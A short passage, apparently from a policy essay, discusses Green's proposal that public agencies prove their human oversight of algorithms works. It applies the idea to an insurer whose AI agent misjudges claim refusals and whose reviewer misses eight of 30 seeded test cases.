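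Green, more radically, would make a public agency show that the planned human oversight works before it adopts an algorithm, and would forbid the agency to use the algorithm until the public has reviewed and approved the agency's case. If an algorithm is too unreliable to use without a reviewer, and the reviewer doesn't catch its errors, the agency should improve the algorithm or stop using it. This demanding standard could keep out a system that makes fewer mistakes than the officials it would replace. Another honest option for an organisation with such a system is to remove the ineffective reviewer and ask for a standing approval based on the system's own results.

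The insurer can't take that option for refusals, because the agent gets 6% of them wrong. If the manager misses eight of 30 seeded cases, her confirmation is too weak a safeguard, and staff should decide those claims themselves until the agent or the review improves.
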